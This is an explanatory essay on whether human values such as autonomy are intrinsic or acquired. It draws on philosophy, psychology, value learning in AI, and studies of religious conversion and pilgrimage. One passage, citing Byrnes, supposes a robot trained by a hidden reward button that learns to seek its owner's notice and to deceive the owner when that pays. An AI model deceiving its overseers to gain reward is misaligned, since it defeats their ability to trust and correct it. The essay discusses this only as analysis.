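# Whether human values such as autonomy are intrinsic or acquired, and what that means for AI

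## What it means for a value to be intrinsic or acquired

A person's values, in the broad sense, are the things they want or care about, such as health, money, friendship and a say in their own affairs. Philosophers divide values into ends, which people want for their own sake, and means, which people want only because they lead to something else. Values also differ in where they come from. Innate values tend to develop across very different upbringings because of how human beings are built, while acquired values come from particular experience, teaching or culture. Writers use "intrinsic" sometimes to mean "wanted as an end" and sometimes to mean "inborn", so asking whether autonomy (governing one's own life) is an intrinsic human value can raise either of two questions, and their answers can differ. Both questions now matter to engineers as well as philosophers, because many AI systems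 learn what to aim for from people's choices and ratings.

### One patient, three questions

Suppose a woman needs a hip operation that several nearby hospitals offer. Her doctor knows all the hospitals and what she cares about, and would choose as well as she would, but she insists on choosing for herself. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) used a similar case in *Freedom counts*, asking 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals on behalf of two identical patients.

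A patient who insists on choosing her own hospital may want the choice for its own sake, or because she expects it to get her a better hospital. Which it is depends on what she believes, not on the facts about her doctor. If she insists because she suspects the doctor of steering patients to a friend's clinic, she wants the choice as a means to good care, even if her suspicion is wrong. One natural test is whether she would still want the choice without its other benefits. Clearer Thinking (2018), a website that runs online studies and courses, defines an "intrinsic value" (meaning an end) as something you would still value if you got nothing else from it. A hammer fails that test, and for most people their own happiness passes. The definition can be hard to apply. The website had to discard about 30% of the data in its own study because participants failed a short quiz on the concept or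 could not define it.

Ferreira and colleagues turn the same idea into a rule for interpreting survey answers. If a participant judges that menu A offers more freedom than menu B, and that the best hospital on B is at least as good as the best on A, but still rates A better overall, she attaches "intrinsic" value to freedom. Here again, the word means that she values freedom as an end. The rule excludes one ulterior purpose, getting a better hospital, but not others. Ferreira and colleagues list several reasons for valuing choice apart from its results, including John Stuart Mill's argument that choosing develops judgment and self-control. A woman who insists on choosing for Mill's reason still values the choice as a means to developing those abilities.

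Where her want came from is a separate question. Perhaps nearly everyone, however they grew up, comes to dislike having others decide for them. Or perhaps doctors ignored her mother, who told her never to let them decide for her. In the second case the value is installed, meaning that other people, institutions or media caused it, intentionally or not.

"Innate" is hard to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reviews the attempts. Every trait needs both genes and an environment, so the word cannot mean "from the genes and not the environment". The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that there is no sensible answer to how much of a person's six feet of height came from each. He suggests that a trait is innate, for a given genetic makeup, if it emerges across a whole range of environments, but he leaves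 open which range. André Ariew treats innateness as a matter of degree, with a trait being more innate the better development shields it from changes in the surroundings. Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery reply that there is no single scale of shielding. The song of the male brown-headed cowbird depends little on hearing other males but a good deal on courtship with females, so whether it looks innate or acquired depends on which influence a biologist studies. Some philosophers and scientists would drop the word altogether. Elizabeth O'Neill proposes a more modest remedy, which is to name the environments every time. In the patient's case, "the wish to choose is innate" means little unless we specify whether the wish appears across families in one rich democracy or also in societies where elders make such decisions.

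The remaining question is whether a person would still endorse a desire if she knew its history. The philosopher John Christman built a theory of autonomy on this idea, and Mele (1993) quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default* that Christman started from the theories of Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, which are based on a person's higher-order attitudes to her own desires, and added the person's history to them.

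*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) discusses a sharper test for moral beliefs, proposed by Bernard Williams. If someone learns that the sole reason she accepts a moral claim is that somebody's power made her accept it, she has no reason to go on accepting it. Because the test applies only when power is the sole reason, it doesn't count against the patient whose mother taught her to distrust doctors if she has since found her own grounds for wanting a say. Her want could still fail Christman's test if she would have resisted her mother's lessons had she noticed them at the time. The two tests also bear on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor or unjust options.

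### Four combinations, one of them doubtful

Role and origin give four combinations.

| | Wanted as an end | Wanted only as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Innate | Relief from pain | Doubtful: water, wanted only because it quenches thirst |
| Acquired | A style of dress that a girl loves because older teenagers wear it | A hammer |

A want can be entirely acquired and still be an end in itself, so its origin doesn't show whether it is an end or a means. An exchange under johnswentworth's online essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) gives an example. The essay contrasts what people actually yearn for with "Goodness", the messages that people spread about what others should value. A commenter objected that this leaves out internalised norms, social rules that a person follows and cares about even when nobody is watching. The commenter described a twelve-year-old who has picked up from celebrities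 and older teenagers the conviction that crop tops with giant sweatpants look wonderful. Her enthusiasm is real, and she would take offence if anyone called it copying. johnswentworth agreed that such a taste is truly hers once the style stirs the yearning on its own, wherever the taste came from. If she yearns only to be liked, the clothes are a means to that end.

The hospital patient could belong in at least three of the four cells. The remaining cell, for values that are innate but held only as a means, is hard to fill. To want something purely as a means, a person must believe that it leads to something else, and people mostly learn such beliefs. Even the best candidate, wanting water when thirsty, seems not to fit. Everyone has this want, and everyone believes that water quenches thirst. But the philosopher Stephen Stich used this belief as a counterexample to a definition he had himself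 suggested, on which a trait is innate if it appears in the normal course of development. The belief appears in everyone, yet it seems wrong to call it innate, since each person can learn it by drinking. A want that rests on the belief is universal for the same reason, and no more innate. To belong in this cell, a value would need both an inborn belief and an inborn end. Infants would have such a value if they expected, before any experience, that an adult's nearness brings safety, and wanted the adult near only for that. This is logically possible, but showing it would take much more evidence than the fact that all infants want adults near.

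People who think the cell is full have usually confused a trait's evolutionary function with a person's purpose. A liking for sweet food probably spread because ancestors who had it ate more energy-rich food. That would explain why a child likes honey, but she reaches for it because she wants the sweetness as an end, not because she is trying to take in energy. In 1919 Knight Dunlap complained of a similar confusion among his fellow psychologists, who grouped behaviours into instincts by the outcomes they tended to produce and then treated the groups as natural facts. One writer posited a "pugnacious instinct" and inferred that war would always be necessary. The same caution applies to autonomy. Even if humans inherited a liking for control because animals with control over their surroundings survived more often, it would not follow that the patient wants to choose her hospital in order to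 survive.

### What people value and what is valuable

So far "end" and "means" have described people's attitudes. "Intrinsic" has another meaning when philosophers ask what is good regardless of anyone's attitude. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that moral philosophers confuse two distinctions. One, between ends and means, concerns how people value a thing, and the other, between intrinsic and extrinsic goods, concerns where its value comes from. Intrinsic goods have their value in themselves, while extrinsic goods get theirs from some other source. The proper opposite of "intrinsic" is therefore "extrinsic", not "instrumental" as most people assume.

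Her best-known example of an extrinsic good that people value as an end is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka that keeps out the cold better. They put it on the list of things they have always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind, so they value it at least partly as an end. Yet it would be absurd to call the coat good in itself, since its value depends on cold weather, money and what fur signifies to other people.

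Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, keeps the two contrasts and fills a gap in each. A man may treasure his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for its own sake or for its effects. So people can value a thing for the sake of something else without valuing it as a means. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew it, so being instrumental is also a way for a thing to be good, not only a way for people to regard it. The patient in the hospital case may value choosing as the man values his ring, because it marks her as a competent adult. She then values the choice neither as a means to a better hospital nor quite for its own sake, and a survey that offers only those two answers will force her to pick one.

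Not everyone accepts Korsgaard's claim that a mink coat can be good as an end. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), describe the older view, on which valuing a thing for its own sake is the same as valuing it for properties it has in itself, so that Korsgaard's two contrasts are really one. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, attacks the examples without defending that view outright. Tucker argues that if something is good as an end, its goodness cannot derive from the goodness of something else. Korsgaard herself calls a coat essentially instrumental, so its worth derives from that of warmth. Tucker concludes that the coat cannot be good as an end and that its extra worth is sentimental. The argument seems strong against the claim that the coat is good as an end, but a person can still want a mink coat as an end, wisely or not.

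The difference between what people value and what is valuable matters throughout this subject. Langton gives the examples of a miser, who loves money for its own sake although money is only useful, and a child, who loves a tattered teddy bear for itself although it has no value at all. On Kant's view, even happiness, which everyone wants as an end, is good only when accompanied by a good will. A survey could therefore show that every respondent wants autonomy as an end without showing that autonomy is good.

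The size of the gap depends on one's theory of value. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard uses "subjectivism" for theories that identify good ends by some psychological state, such as desire. On those theories the gap nearly disappears. G. E. Moore, her example of an objectivist, holds that goodness is a property ends have whether or not anyone cares about them, which makes surveys of desire irrelevant. Korsgaard's own position, which she finds in Kant, is between the two. She holds that rational choice can make a thing good, so it matters a great deal whether the patient's insistence is a reasoned choice or a reflex.

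### Four senses of autonomy

Autonomy has its own ambiguities, and a person can want it in one sense while caring little for it in another.

Economists usually use "autonomy" to mean having the choice. They study what people will give up to keep a decision right, which is the right to make a given choice themselves. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz measured "intrinsic" preferences for choice autonomy in nine countries, meaning preferences for making a choice oneself when doing so brings no other benefit. "Intrinsic" here means valued as an end, whether or not the preference is innate.

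Independence from others is different from having the right to decide. The patient might hold that right and use it to do whatever her sister tells her, which would leave her with little independence. Freundt and Herz found that, within countries, people who valued self-reliance had a stronger preference for choosing. Across the nine countries, however, the strength of that preference was not related to measures of individualism. With only nine countries, the finding is no more than suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat a liking for choice and an individualist culture as the same thing.

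A person can also act willingly, or wholeheartedly, on an idea that came from someone else. If the patient trusted her doctor and gladly left the decision to the doctor, she would give up the choice and some independence but would still be acting willingly. A patient whose family nags her into choosing for herself keeps the choice and her independence but acts unwillingly.

In its broadest sense, which is also the usual one in philosophy, autonomy means governing one's own life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* defines it as a capacity for self-determination or self-governance. It separates personal autonomy, which is deciding for oneself and pursuing a course in life, from the moral autonomy that philosophers trace to Kant, which is the capacity to give oneself the moral law rather than merely follow other people's commands. Some philosophers divide self-government further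 into being free from another's direction and actively directing oneself. Christman, in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, suspects that the two can't be separated, because a full account of self-direction would have to list the kinds of interference that must be absent. On either view, people can govern their lives without making every choice themselves. A woman with a demanding job and three children may exercise her autonomy by leaving a hospital decision to her doctor so that she can spend the time on other things.

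### How a machine learns what people value

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or words, so that an AI can act on it. According to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post on the approach, the AI needs at least a definition of "human values" to determine what it should learn. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of inferring values through the example of an AI assistant that observes a woman named Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't reveal whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The same problem arises with the hospital patient. If she values making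 the choice as an end in itself, the assistant should lay out the options and let her decide, but if she wants only the best care, it may do better to find the best hospital and book it.

Computer scientists describe the difference with a reward function and a value function. The reward function gives each situation a number for how good it is in itself. The value function gives each situation a number for the total reward a person can expect to follow from it. ("Value" here is a technical term, unrelated to values in the ordinary sense.) For someone with a toothache, sitting in a dentist's chair has a low reward but a high value. Ends belong in the reward function, and means show up in the value function. People take both into account when they choose, so Alice may have chosen her plate of vegetables for its high reward, its high value or some of each, and the assistant cannot tell which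 from the choice alone.

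## How a means or a taught rule becomes an end

The hospital patient whose mother taught her to distrust doctors may at first have wanted a say in her treatment only as protection against bad care, and may now want it however good the care is. If so, something she wanted as a means has become an end. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen, but according to one influential theory in economics, basic wants don't change at all.

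### Association and habit

Money is the classic example of a means that becomes an end. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), pointed out that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, because its worth lies entirely in what it buys. But because money helps people get so many other things, they come to associate it with those things and eventually want it for itself. Mill's evidence was that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and keeps growing in people who have lost interest in what it could buy. He thought people come to want power and fame in much the same way, though these may also give some pleasure from the start. He also thought that people first behave well to gain pleasure and especially to avoid pain, and that some come to love virtue for itself.

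Mill also believed that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He reconciled the two claims by saying that money, for the miser, has become part of happiness. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a "naked and glaring contradiction". Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are neither. Mill could answer that the miser enjoys having the coins, but then the enjoyment seems to be the end and the coins a means to it. Moore's objection is serious for Mill's theory of happiness but much less so for his psychology, since anyone who thinks that people have many ends can accept that money becomes one of them by association.

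Mill also warned that people often keep doing something out of habit after they have stopped wanting it, so persistence alone doesn't show that they want it as an end.

The warning applies to much of the evidence collected by the psychologist Gordon Allport. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he opposed colleagues who traced every adult motive to a few inborn instincts. By "autonomy" he meant that a motive no longer depends on its origin, not that a person governs their own life. In one of his examples, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, and still longs for it years later as a wealthy banker. In another, a woman who never wanted her baby looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law, but comes to love it through caring for it. Her love can survive even if the child grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings. In Allport's view, the adult motive is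 connected to the original one only historically, as a tree is to its seed.

Allport's experimental evidence is less persuasive than his stories. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full. Another researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month later the ears had healed, but the rats were still making far more cleaning movements than normal. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. Habit would explain all three results, and it would be odd to say that the rats valued scratching as an end. The sailor is a better example because he longs for the sea when he is nowhere near it, which habit doesn't explain. But Allport used him as an illustration and didn't study him, so field evidence of changing values is a better guide to how often such changes happen.

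William McDougall, a psychologist who defended the instinct theory, objected to ideas of this kind. If a means can become a motive, he asked, why don't people develop a passion for walking or getting dressed, which they have practised to perfection? Allport replied that only unfinished skills motivate people. A toddler walks for the sake of walking until she has mastered it, while a scholar never runs out of problems. He counted love among the things that nobody perfects. This reply accounts for the devoted mother, but it makes it hard to predict which activities will become ends.

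### What the brain treats as a reward

Neither Mill nor Allport could say what in the brain makes the difference between wanting something as an end and wanting it as a means. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed an answer based on research into learning. Put simply, the brain compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

A positive learning signal makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. "Reward" is a technical term for whatever sets off this kind of learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use one's representation of it to drive such learning. He and Nomy Arpaly later developed this into a theory of "intrinsic" desires, meaning desires for ends. *The Revised Reward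 Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells their example of Juan, a novice dancer. Juan matches his partner's step and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or more likely the approval it expressed.

The theory also explains how new ends could form. The encyclopedia describes a baby who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom as ends, and whose mother usually appears shortly before the baby gets either. If the baby realises that she brings these things about, it will want her nearby as a means. Even without that realisation, the repeated pairing can make her presence rewarding, so that the baby wants it as an end. On this account, a new end can form through experience alone, without the belief about consequences that wanting a means requires.

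Pairing doesn't always produce an end, though. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues (1992) gave monkeys apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. In early trials, the monkeys' dopamine system, which Schroeder takes to carry the learning signal, responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys knew the task, it responded to the light instead of the juice, which they now fully expected. Pober interprets the light as a cue, which the monkey welcomes because it still wants the juice. He accepts that a cue can become an end as well, but we can't tell from pairing alone when it has. The baby may value its mother as an end, or only welcome her as a sign that food is coming.

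Pober also disagrees with Arpaly and Schroeder about which part of the calculation is the desire. In one example, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a boy. As an adult he buys one, his mouth waters, and he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he didn't really want the bar, because it gave him no reward; he wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it. Pober thinks it obvious that Homer wanted the bar, and so identifies desire with the brain's expectation of reward. His main argument is that a desire has to move someone to act before he gets what he wants, and only the expectation can be active then. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this view in 2014 and rejected it, because an expectation is a prediction, which can turn out false, whereas desires are neither true nor false. Pober thinks this objection rests on a mistaken idea of what desires must be like.

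This matters in drug addiction, for example, where the brain consistently overestimates how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder consider the overestimate a faulty forecast rather than a desire, while Pober considers it part of desiring the drug. Mill's miser raises the same question, because he would behave the same way whether gold had become a reward for him or his brain kept predicting rewards from spending that he will never do.

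Critics doubt Schroeder's account of what desire is. A review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions the step from "reward" in the technical sense to "reward" in the ordinary sense, which involves deserving something or consciously working for it. The theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel anything could have desires as long as it could learn in the right way, which many people find hard to believe. Even if desire is something else, people could still acquire new ends through reward learning.

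Reasoning may also create new ends. The philosopher Michael Smith suggests that a man who believes he would want to give to poor countries if he were fully rational will tend to start wanting to give for its own sake. It is hard to tell whether he has gained a new end, because he may have wanted all along to do what is rational or moral, and now sees giving as an instance of it. In that case, his desire to give is what philosophers call a "realizer" desire. Someone who wants to avoid shouting at a noisy drunk because he wants to be civil has one too, since not shouting is a way of being civil rather than a means to it.

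### Rules that people follow unwatched

A taught rule can become an end in the same way. A child may at first share her toys to avoid a scolding, but later share them even when no adult is around, and feel ashamed if she doesn't. Sharing has then become an internalised norm. This capacity to internalise norms needs explaining, because someone who only pretended to care could often do better.

The economist Herbert Gintis offered an evolutionary answer in 2003. In his model, a gene for internalising norms can persist if the norms people teach mostly benefit those who follow them, as rules about hygiene do. Once people have a general tendency to internalise what they are taught, norms that harm the individual, such as self-sacrifice, can spread along with the beneficial ones.

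Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson (2017) reached a similar conclusion by simulating groups whose members could contribute to joint efforts and punish those who didn't. The simulated people cared only about material payoffs at first, but could evolve to care about following norms as well. This internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when groups encouraged members to punish free riders than when they encouraged only participation. Most people ended up caring about norms to a moderate degree, though in some runs a few ignored norms completely and a few would make extreme sacrifices for the group. These models make it plausible that humans have an innate capacity to acquire ends from one another, but they don't show what happens in a particular child's mind when she internalises a rule.

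Experiments on copying come closer to that. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so the useless steps were easy to spot, the chimpanzees tended to skip them but the children kept copying them. The children may have thought the steps were necessary or wanted to please the adult, and in either case the steps would be means. But Ben Kenward (2012) found that preschoolers also protested when a puppet left out a useless step, which suggests that they saw the step as part of the proper way to do things. Children can think a step is required without wanting it for its own sake, so the experiments show how readily children pick up arbitrary rules but leave open whether the rules become ends.

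### Approval as an inborn reward

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has proposed a mechanism for that last step. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) starts with the brain's inborn rewards, which make pain bad and eating good when one is hungry. Byrnes thinks one of these is an "Approval Reward". Byrnes was also the commenter who described the twelve-year-old girl in love with crop tops and giant sweatpants, and she can serve as an example. When she and another person are paying attention to each other, she feels good if the other person seems pleased and bad if they seem displeased. The effect is strongest with people she likes or looks up to, such as older teenagers.

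The girl then starts to feel the reward even when no one else is there. Alone in her room, she puts on the sweatpants, imagines what the older teenagers would think, and gets a weaker version of the same good feeling. Byrnes suspects that most people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing. The clothes therefore keep rewarding her, and she experiences the reward as pride. Finally, the reward shapes what she wants to want. When she thinks about herself, she also thinks about how she looks to others, so it feels good to be a person who loves this style. By now she experiences the taste as entirely her own. On this account, only the drive that made her receptive to sweatpants is innate.

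Byrnes contrasts the girl with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot seems to be following the rules. Byrnes expects that the robot would learn to want its owner to notice it following the rules, and would deceive the owner when that worked better. The girl's reward instead responds to her own thoughts, including thoughts about approval that nobody is there to give. The same idea adds to Mill's account of money. Someone saving for a car may enjoy saving long before she buys it because she is proud of her thrift and imagines her friends admiring it. Saving then becomes attractive because of its link with approval, not with the car.

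The hypothesis fits everyday experience well, but there is little direct evidence for it. Byrnes attributes the reward to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, that neuroscientists have yet to identify. It is also unclear whether the clothes ever become an end. If every thought of them pleases the girl only because she imagines being admired, then approval is the end and the clothes are one way to get it. One test is whether she still likes the clothes after the older teenagers move on to another style. If her enthusiasm fades within weeks, imagined approval was probably sustaining it. If she still loves sweatpants at thirty, when nobody she admires would wear them, they have become an end, much as the sea did for Allport's sailor. On Schroeder's theory, this would happen because approval accompanied the clothes so often that they became rewarding in themselves.

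Approval could also be a learned reward rather than an inborn one. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that general learning abilities, together with the right social surroundings, can explain why people respond to approval, with no special adaptation for learning norms. Approval and disapproval let people learn before they suffer the consequences of a mistake. A scolded child learns to avoid a poisonous mushroom without eating it, and a farmer whose neighbour frowns at his technique can learn that it is bad before the crop fails. But the paper uses "norm" for any regularity in behaviour, so it explains how rules spread and not why people come to care about them. One way to test whether approval is an inborn or a learned reward would be to see whether babies respond to it before they have had a chance to learn that it brings food or comfort.

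### Fixed tastes and growing skill

In every account so far, people can gain new ends. Stigler and Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists should explain behaviour without assuming this. They treated basic tastes as the same for everyone and constant over time, and explained differences in behaviour through prices, incomes and "consumption capital", the skill and experience that make a person better at enjoying something.

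Their best-known example is music. A listener doesn't want hours of music as such. She wants music appreciation, *M*, which she produces from listening time, *t*, and skill, *S*. Her satisfaction, *U*, depends on *M* and on everything else she consumes, *Z*:

*U* = *U*(*M*, *Z*), where *M* = *M*(*t*, *S*)

Past listening and musical education increase *S*, so she gets more appreciation from an hour of listening than she used to, but the function *U* does not change.

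A made-up example shows how this can look like a growing love of music. Suppose a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening and listens for four hours a week. Some years later she gets two units an hour, so each unit takes half as much time. If this makes her want twelve units a week, she will listen for six hours, and her friends will say that she has fallen in love with music. If it makes her want only six, she will listen for three hours, less than when she started. Stigler and Becker would say that her basic taste has not changed in either case and that she has just become better at listening.

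A commentary in Mises Daily, an online economics publication, objects that this rules out changes in taste by definition. The objection has force if we can observe only behaviour. As *S* rises, the listener's preferences between hours of music and other things shift. Someone who saw only how she spent her time and money could not tell whether she had acquired a new taste or a new skill.

To decide between the accounts, we would need to measure skill separately, for example by testing whether she can follow a theme through a fugue. If Stigler and Becker are right, people with the same skill, income and prices should want about the same amount of music, and nobody's appetite for it should jump while their skill stays the same. The survey evidence isn't precise enough to test this. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of culture, cites Italian data showing that people who take part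 in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians stick to popular music. Training may have given the musicians the skill to enjoy more kinds of music, or new ends. Or perhaps people with broad tastes are more likely to take up an instrument.

The chapter also discusses "learning by consuming", the idea that people find out what they like by trying it. Pober gives the example of Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to be polite to her host, and loves them. One bite is hardly enough to build much skill, so her case is hard for Stigler and Becker to explain. But it doesn't show that she acquired a new end either, since she may have discovered a taste she already had.

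The miser is a harder case for Stigler and Becker, because hoarding money doesn't obviously make anyone better at enjoying it. They could say he is using the money to produce something else that everyone wants, such as security. One could test this by guaranteeing him a comfortable income for life and seeing whether he stops hoarding. If he doesn't, and a defender of the theory proposes another hidden want, it becomes unclear what could count against the theory. Stigler and Becker treat fashion similarly, as a way of producing social distinction. They and Byrnes both trace the girl's love of sweatpants to a more basic want that stays the same while fashions change. If she still loved the sweatpants long after they had stopped earning her any distinction or approval, Stigler and Becker would have to find another explanation, while Byrnes could say the style had become an end.

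### The dispute over "Goodness"

Several of these ideas came up in a November 2025 online argument about *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, an essay by John Wentworth (johnswentworth) that distinguishes what people yearn for from "Goodness", which is what others tell them to value. Wentworth's own values included a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work, while Goodness included sharing toys, obeying teachers and not picking one's nose. Wentworth argued that when the two conflict, Goodness usually fails to change the yearning and just makes people miserable. For example, a gay man in a disapproving society is still attracted to men, but may also feel ashamed. Wentworth didn't recommend ignoring Goodness altogether, since people who do that tend to lose their friends, money or freedom.

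Byrnes objected that Wentworth's two categories should be three. The girl has internalised some norms, such as her friends' style of dress, but not others, such as her parents' talk about kindness, which makes her roll her eyes. She also has desires that don't come from norms, such as the way she likes to arrange her pillows at night, which she has never mentioned to anyone. Wentworth's contrast covers the last two categories but leaves out internalised norms.

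Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, thought the contrast between "yearning" and "goodness" was confused. "Yearning" describes how the mind represents a value, as a gut feeling rather than a belief that can be put into words. "Goodness" describes where a value came from. Kulveit said that sorting values into these two groups is like sorting computers into Unix machines and laptops, when many are both. Many values that people learn from others end up as gut feelings. Another commenter pointed out that people can also hold values with little feeling attached. The commenter firmly believed in helping sick friends but found the prospect of doing a sick friend's grocery shopping merely annoying. People can hold a value like this without much yearning of any kind, even if, as Wentworth might reply, this commenter yearns for the friend to get well and the shopping is only a means.

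Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about ethics, raised the example of communists who yearned for communism so intensely that they endured hardship and even torture for it. Other people's ideas had changed what they yearned for, not just what they felt they ought to want. Wentworth agreed that this happens, and conceded that once a meme triggers such feelings directly, it has become part of the person's actual values. He compared the process to taking heroin. People usually have good reason, given their present values, to avoid having those values overwritten, but once it has happened, they have no particular reason of their own to reverse it. Whether other people should respect values acquired this way is a separate question.

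The concession brings Wentworth close to Byrnes. But yearning isn't a reliable test of whether something has become an end, as another commenter's example shows. Pavlov's dog probably feels good when it hears the bell because it expects food. It would feel good whether it had come to value the bell itself or still valued only the food, so we can't tell which is true from the feeling alone.

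## Evidence that culture, conversion and exposure change what people want

Large studies show that a religious course, a pilgrimage, a school textbook or a political system can change what people say they want. But as with Pavlov's dog, researchers still have to work out whether a person who wants something new has gained a new goal or a new belief about how to reach a goal she always had.

### New ends or new beliefs

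Suppose a woman converts to a religion and starts to fast. She may have come to care about fasting for its own sake, as an act of devotion. Or she may have the same ends as before, including her own happiness, and now believe that God rewards fasting after death. Let *f* stand for how much she wants to fast as an end, *p* for how likely she thinks it is that fasting earns a reward, and *r* for how much she wants the reward:

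desire to fast = *f* + *p* × *r*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *r* is 10 and that before her conversion *f* is 0 and *p* is 0.1, so her desire to fast is 1. If a preacher persuades her that a reward is fairly likely, raising *p* to 0.5, her desire rises to 5 although her ends are the same. If *p* instead stays at 0.1 and *f* rises to 4, her desire also rises to 5. She would fast equally often in both cases, and might explain herself in much the same words. But if she then lost her faith and *p* fell to 0, her desire would fall to 0 in the first case and only to 4 in the second.

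Researchers can rarely remove a belief to see which wants remain, so they rely on weaker tests. They can measure people's beliefs and check whether they explain the new wants, or look for new wants in areas where people had nothing new to learn. They also have to consider that people may only have become more willing to say what they already thought, without any change in their ends or beliefs.

Researchers first need to show that an experience caused a change in what people want. People who convert or go on a pilgrimage may already be changing in other ways, so comparing them with people who do neither proves little. The best studies look at experiences that people had by chance, or at least for reasons unrelated to what they wanted.

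### Conversion and pilgrimage

Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2018), in *Randomizing Religion*, came close to assigning conversion at random. They tested an evangelical Protestant programme of 15 weekly half-hour sessions on Christian values and theology, using results from 6,276 extremely poor households in the Philippines. Six months after the programme ended, households randomly assigned to it were more religious and had higher incomes than the rest, but they were no more satisfied with life and gave their economic position relative to others a lower rating. After thirty months the difference in religious intensity had disappeared, but these households were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant.

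So people kept the new denomination after losing the extra fervour. We would not expect this if the sessions had made devotion a lasting end for them, though some may have stayed Protestant out of conviction and others because of habit or new friends. The higher income is just as ambiguous. Exploratory analysis suggests that it came from greater grit, but a woman may persevere because she has come to admire perseverance or because she thinks God will reward it. The results fit both new beliefs and new ends, though new beliefs are a natural first guess because theology consists largely of claims about what the world is like.

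Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009), in *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, took advantage of a real lottery. The Hajj is the pilgrimage to Mecca that Islam requires of everyone who can afford it. Pakistan had too few visas for the Hajj of January 2006 and gave out most of its own allocation by lot. Of 134,948 applicants, 59% won. Five to eight months after the pilgrimage, interviewers questioned 1,605 winners and losers, all of them Sunni Muslims from Punjab province. Nearly all the winners had gone, but so had 11% of the losers, who had found another route, such as a private tour operator. A plain comparison of winners with losers would therefore understate the effect. Put simply, the correction is to divide by the difference in how many went:

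effect of the Hajj = (winners' average − losers' average) ÷ (0.99 − 0.11)

The result applies to people who would go if they won and stay at home if they lost.

Most of the effects were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a shift of 0.15 would typically move someone from the middle of the group to above about 56% of it. On individual questions, the share of people who regularly fasted outside Ramadan nearly doubled, to about 9%. The share who wanted their daughters or granddaughters to work rose from 54% to 60%, and the share who called Osama bin Laden's goals incorrect rose from 6.8% to 13.1%. Pilgrims also became less attached to South Asian customs such as using amulets.

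Much of this seems to come from learning. Pilgrims came home knowing more about the variety of opinion within Islam, though no more about formal doctrine. Their opinion of Indonesians, the foreign pilgrims they had seen the most of, improved most. One older woman remembered an Indonesian giving her Vicks VapoRub when she had the flu. Pilgrims who travelled in small parties, and so had more chance to mix with foreigners, also warmed more to other nationalities.

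Clingingsmith and colleagues suggest how this might work for views about women. A Pakistani woman sees an Indonesian woman dealing with her husband as an equal, sees that she is no less pious for it, and may conclude that she could do the same. If so, her goal is still to live as a good Muslim, but she has learned that this allows more than she had thought. The limits of the change fit this explanation, since pilgrims were no more willing than other applicants to question Islamic inheritance rules that favour men, or a husband's authority at home.

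Another result is harder to explain as learning. The Hajj made people 22% more likely to say that followers of different religions are equal, but only Muslims may take part, so pilgrims could not have learned this by meeting people of other religions there. They may have generalised from the Muslims they met, which would be a change of belief, or they may have come to care about equality more widely. Or they may already have held tolerant opinions and felt that, as returned pilgrims, they could safely express them. Clingingsmith and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, but they found no sign that pilgrims gained social standing, which counts somewhat against it.

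The women who went on the Hajj also reported more distress than those who didn't. Poor health after an exhausting journey probably explains part of this. Clingingsmith and colleagues think some of it may come from the contrast between the relative equality of the Hajj and daily life in Pakistan. A woman could feel that contrast because she had begun to want equality, or because she had always wanted it and now knew that other Muslim women had more of it.

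### A new politics textbook

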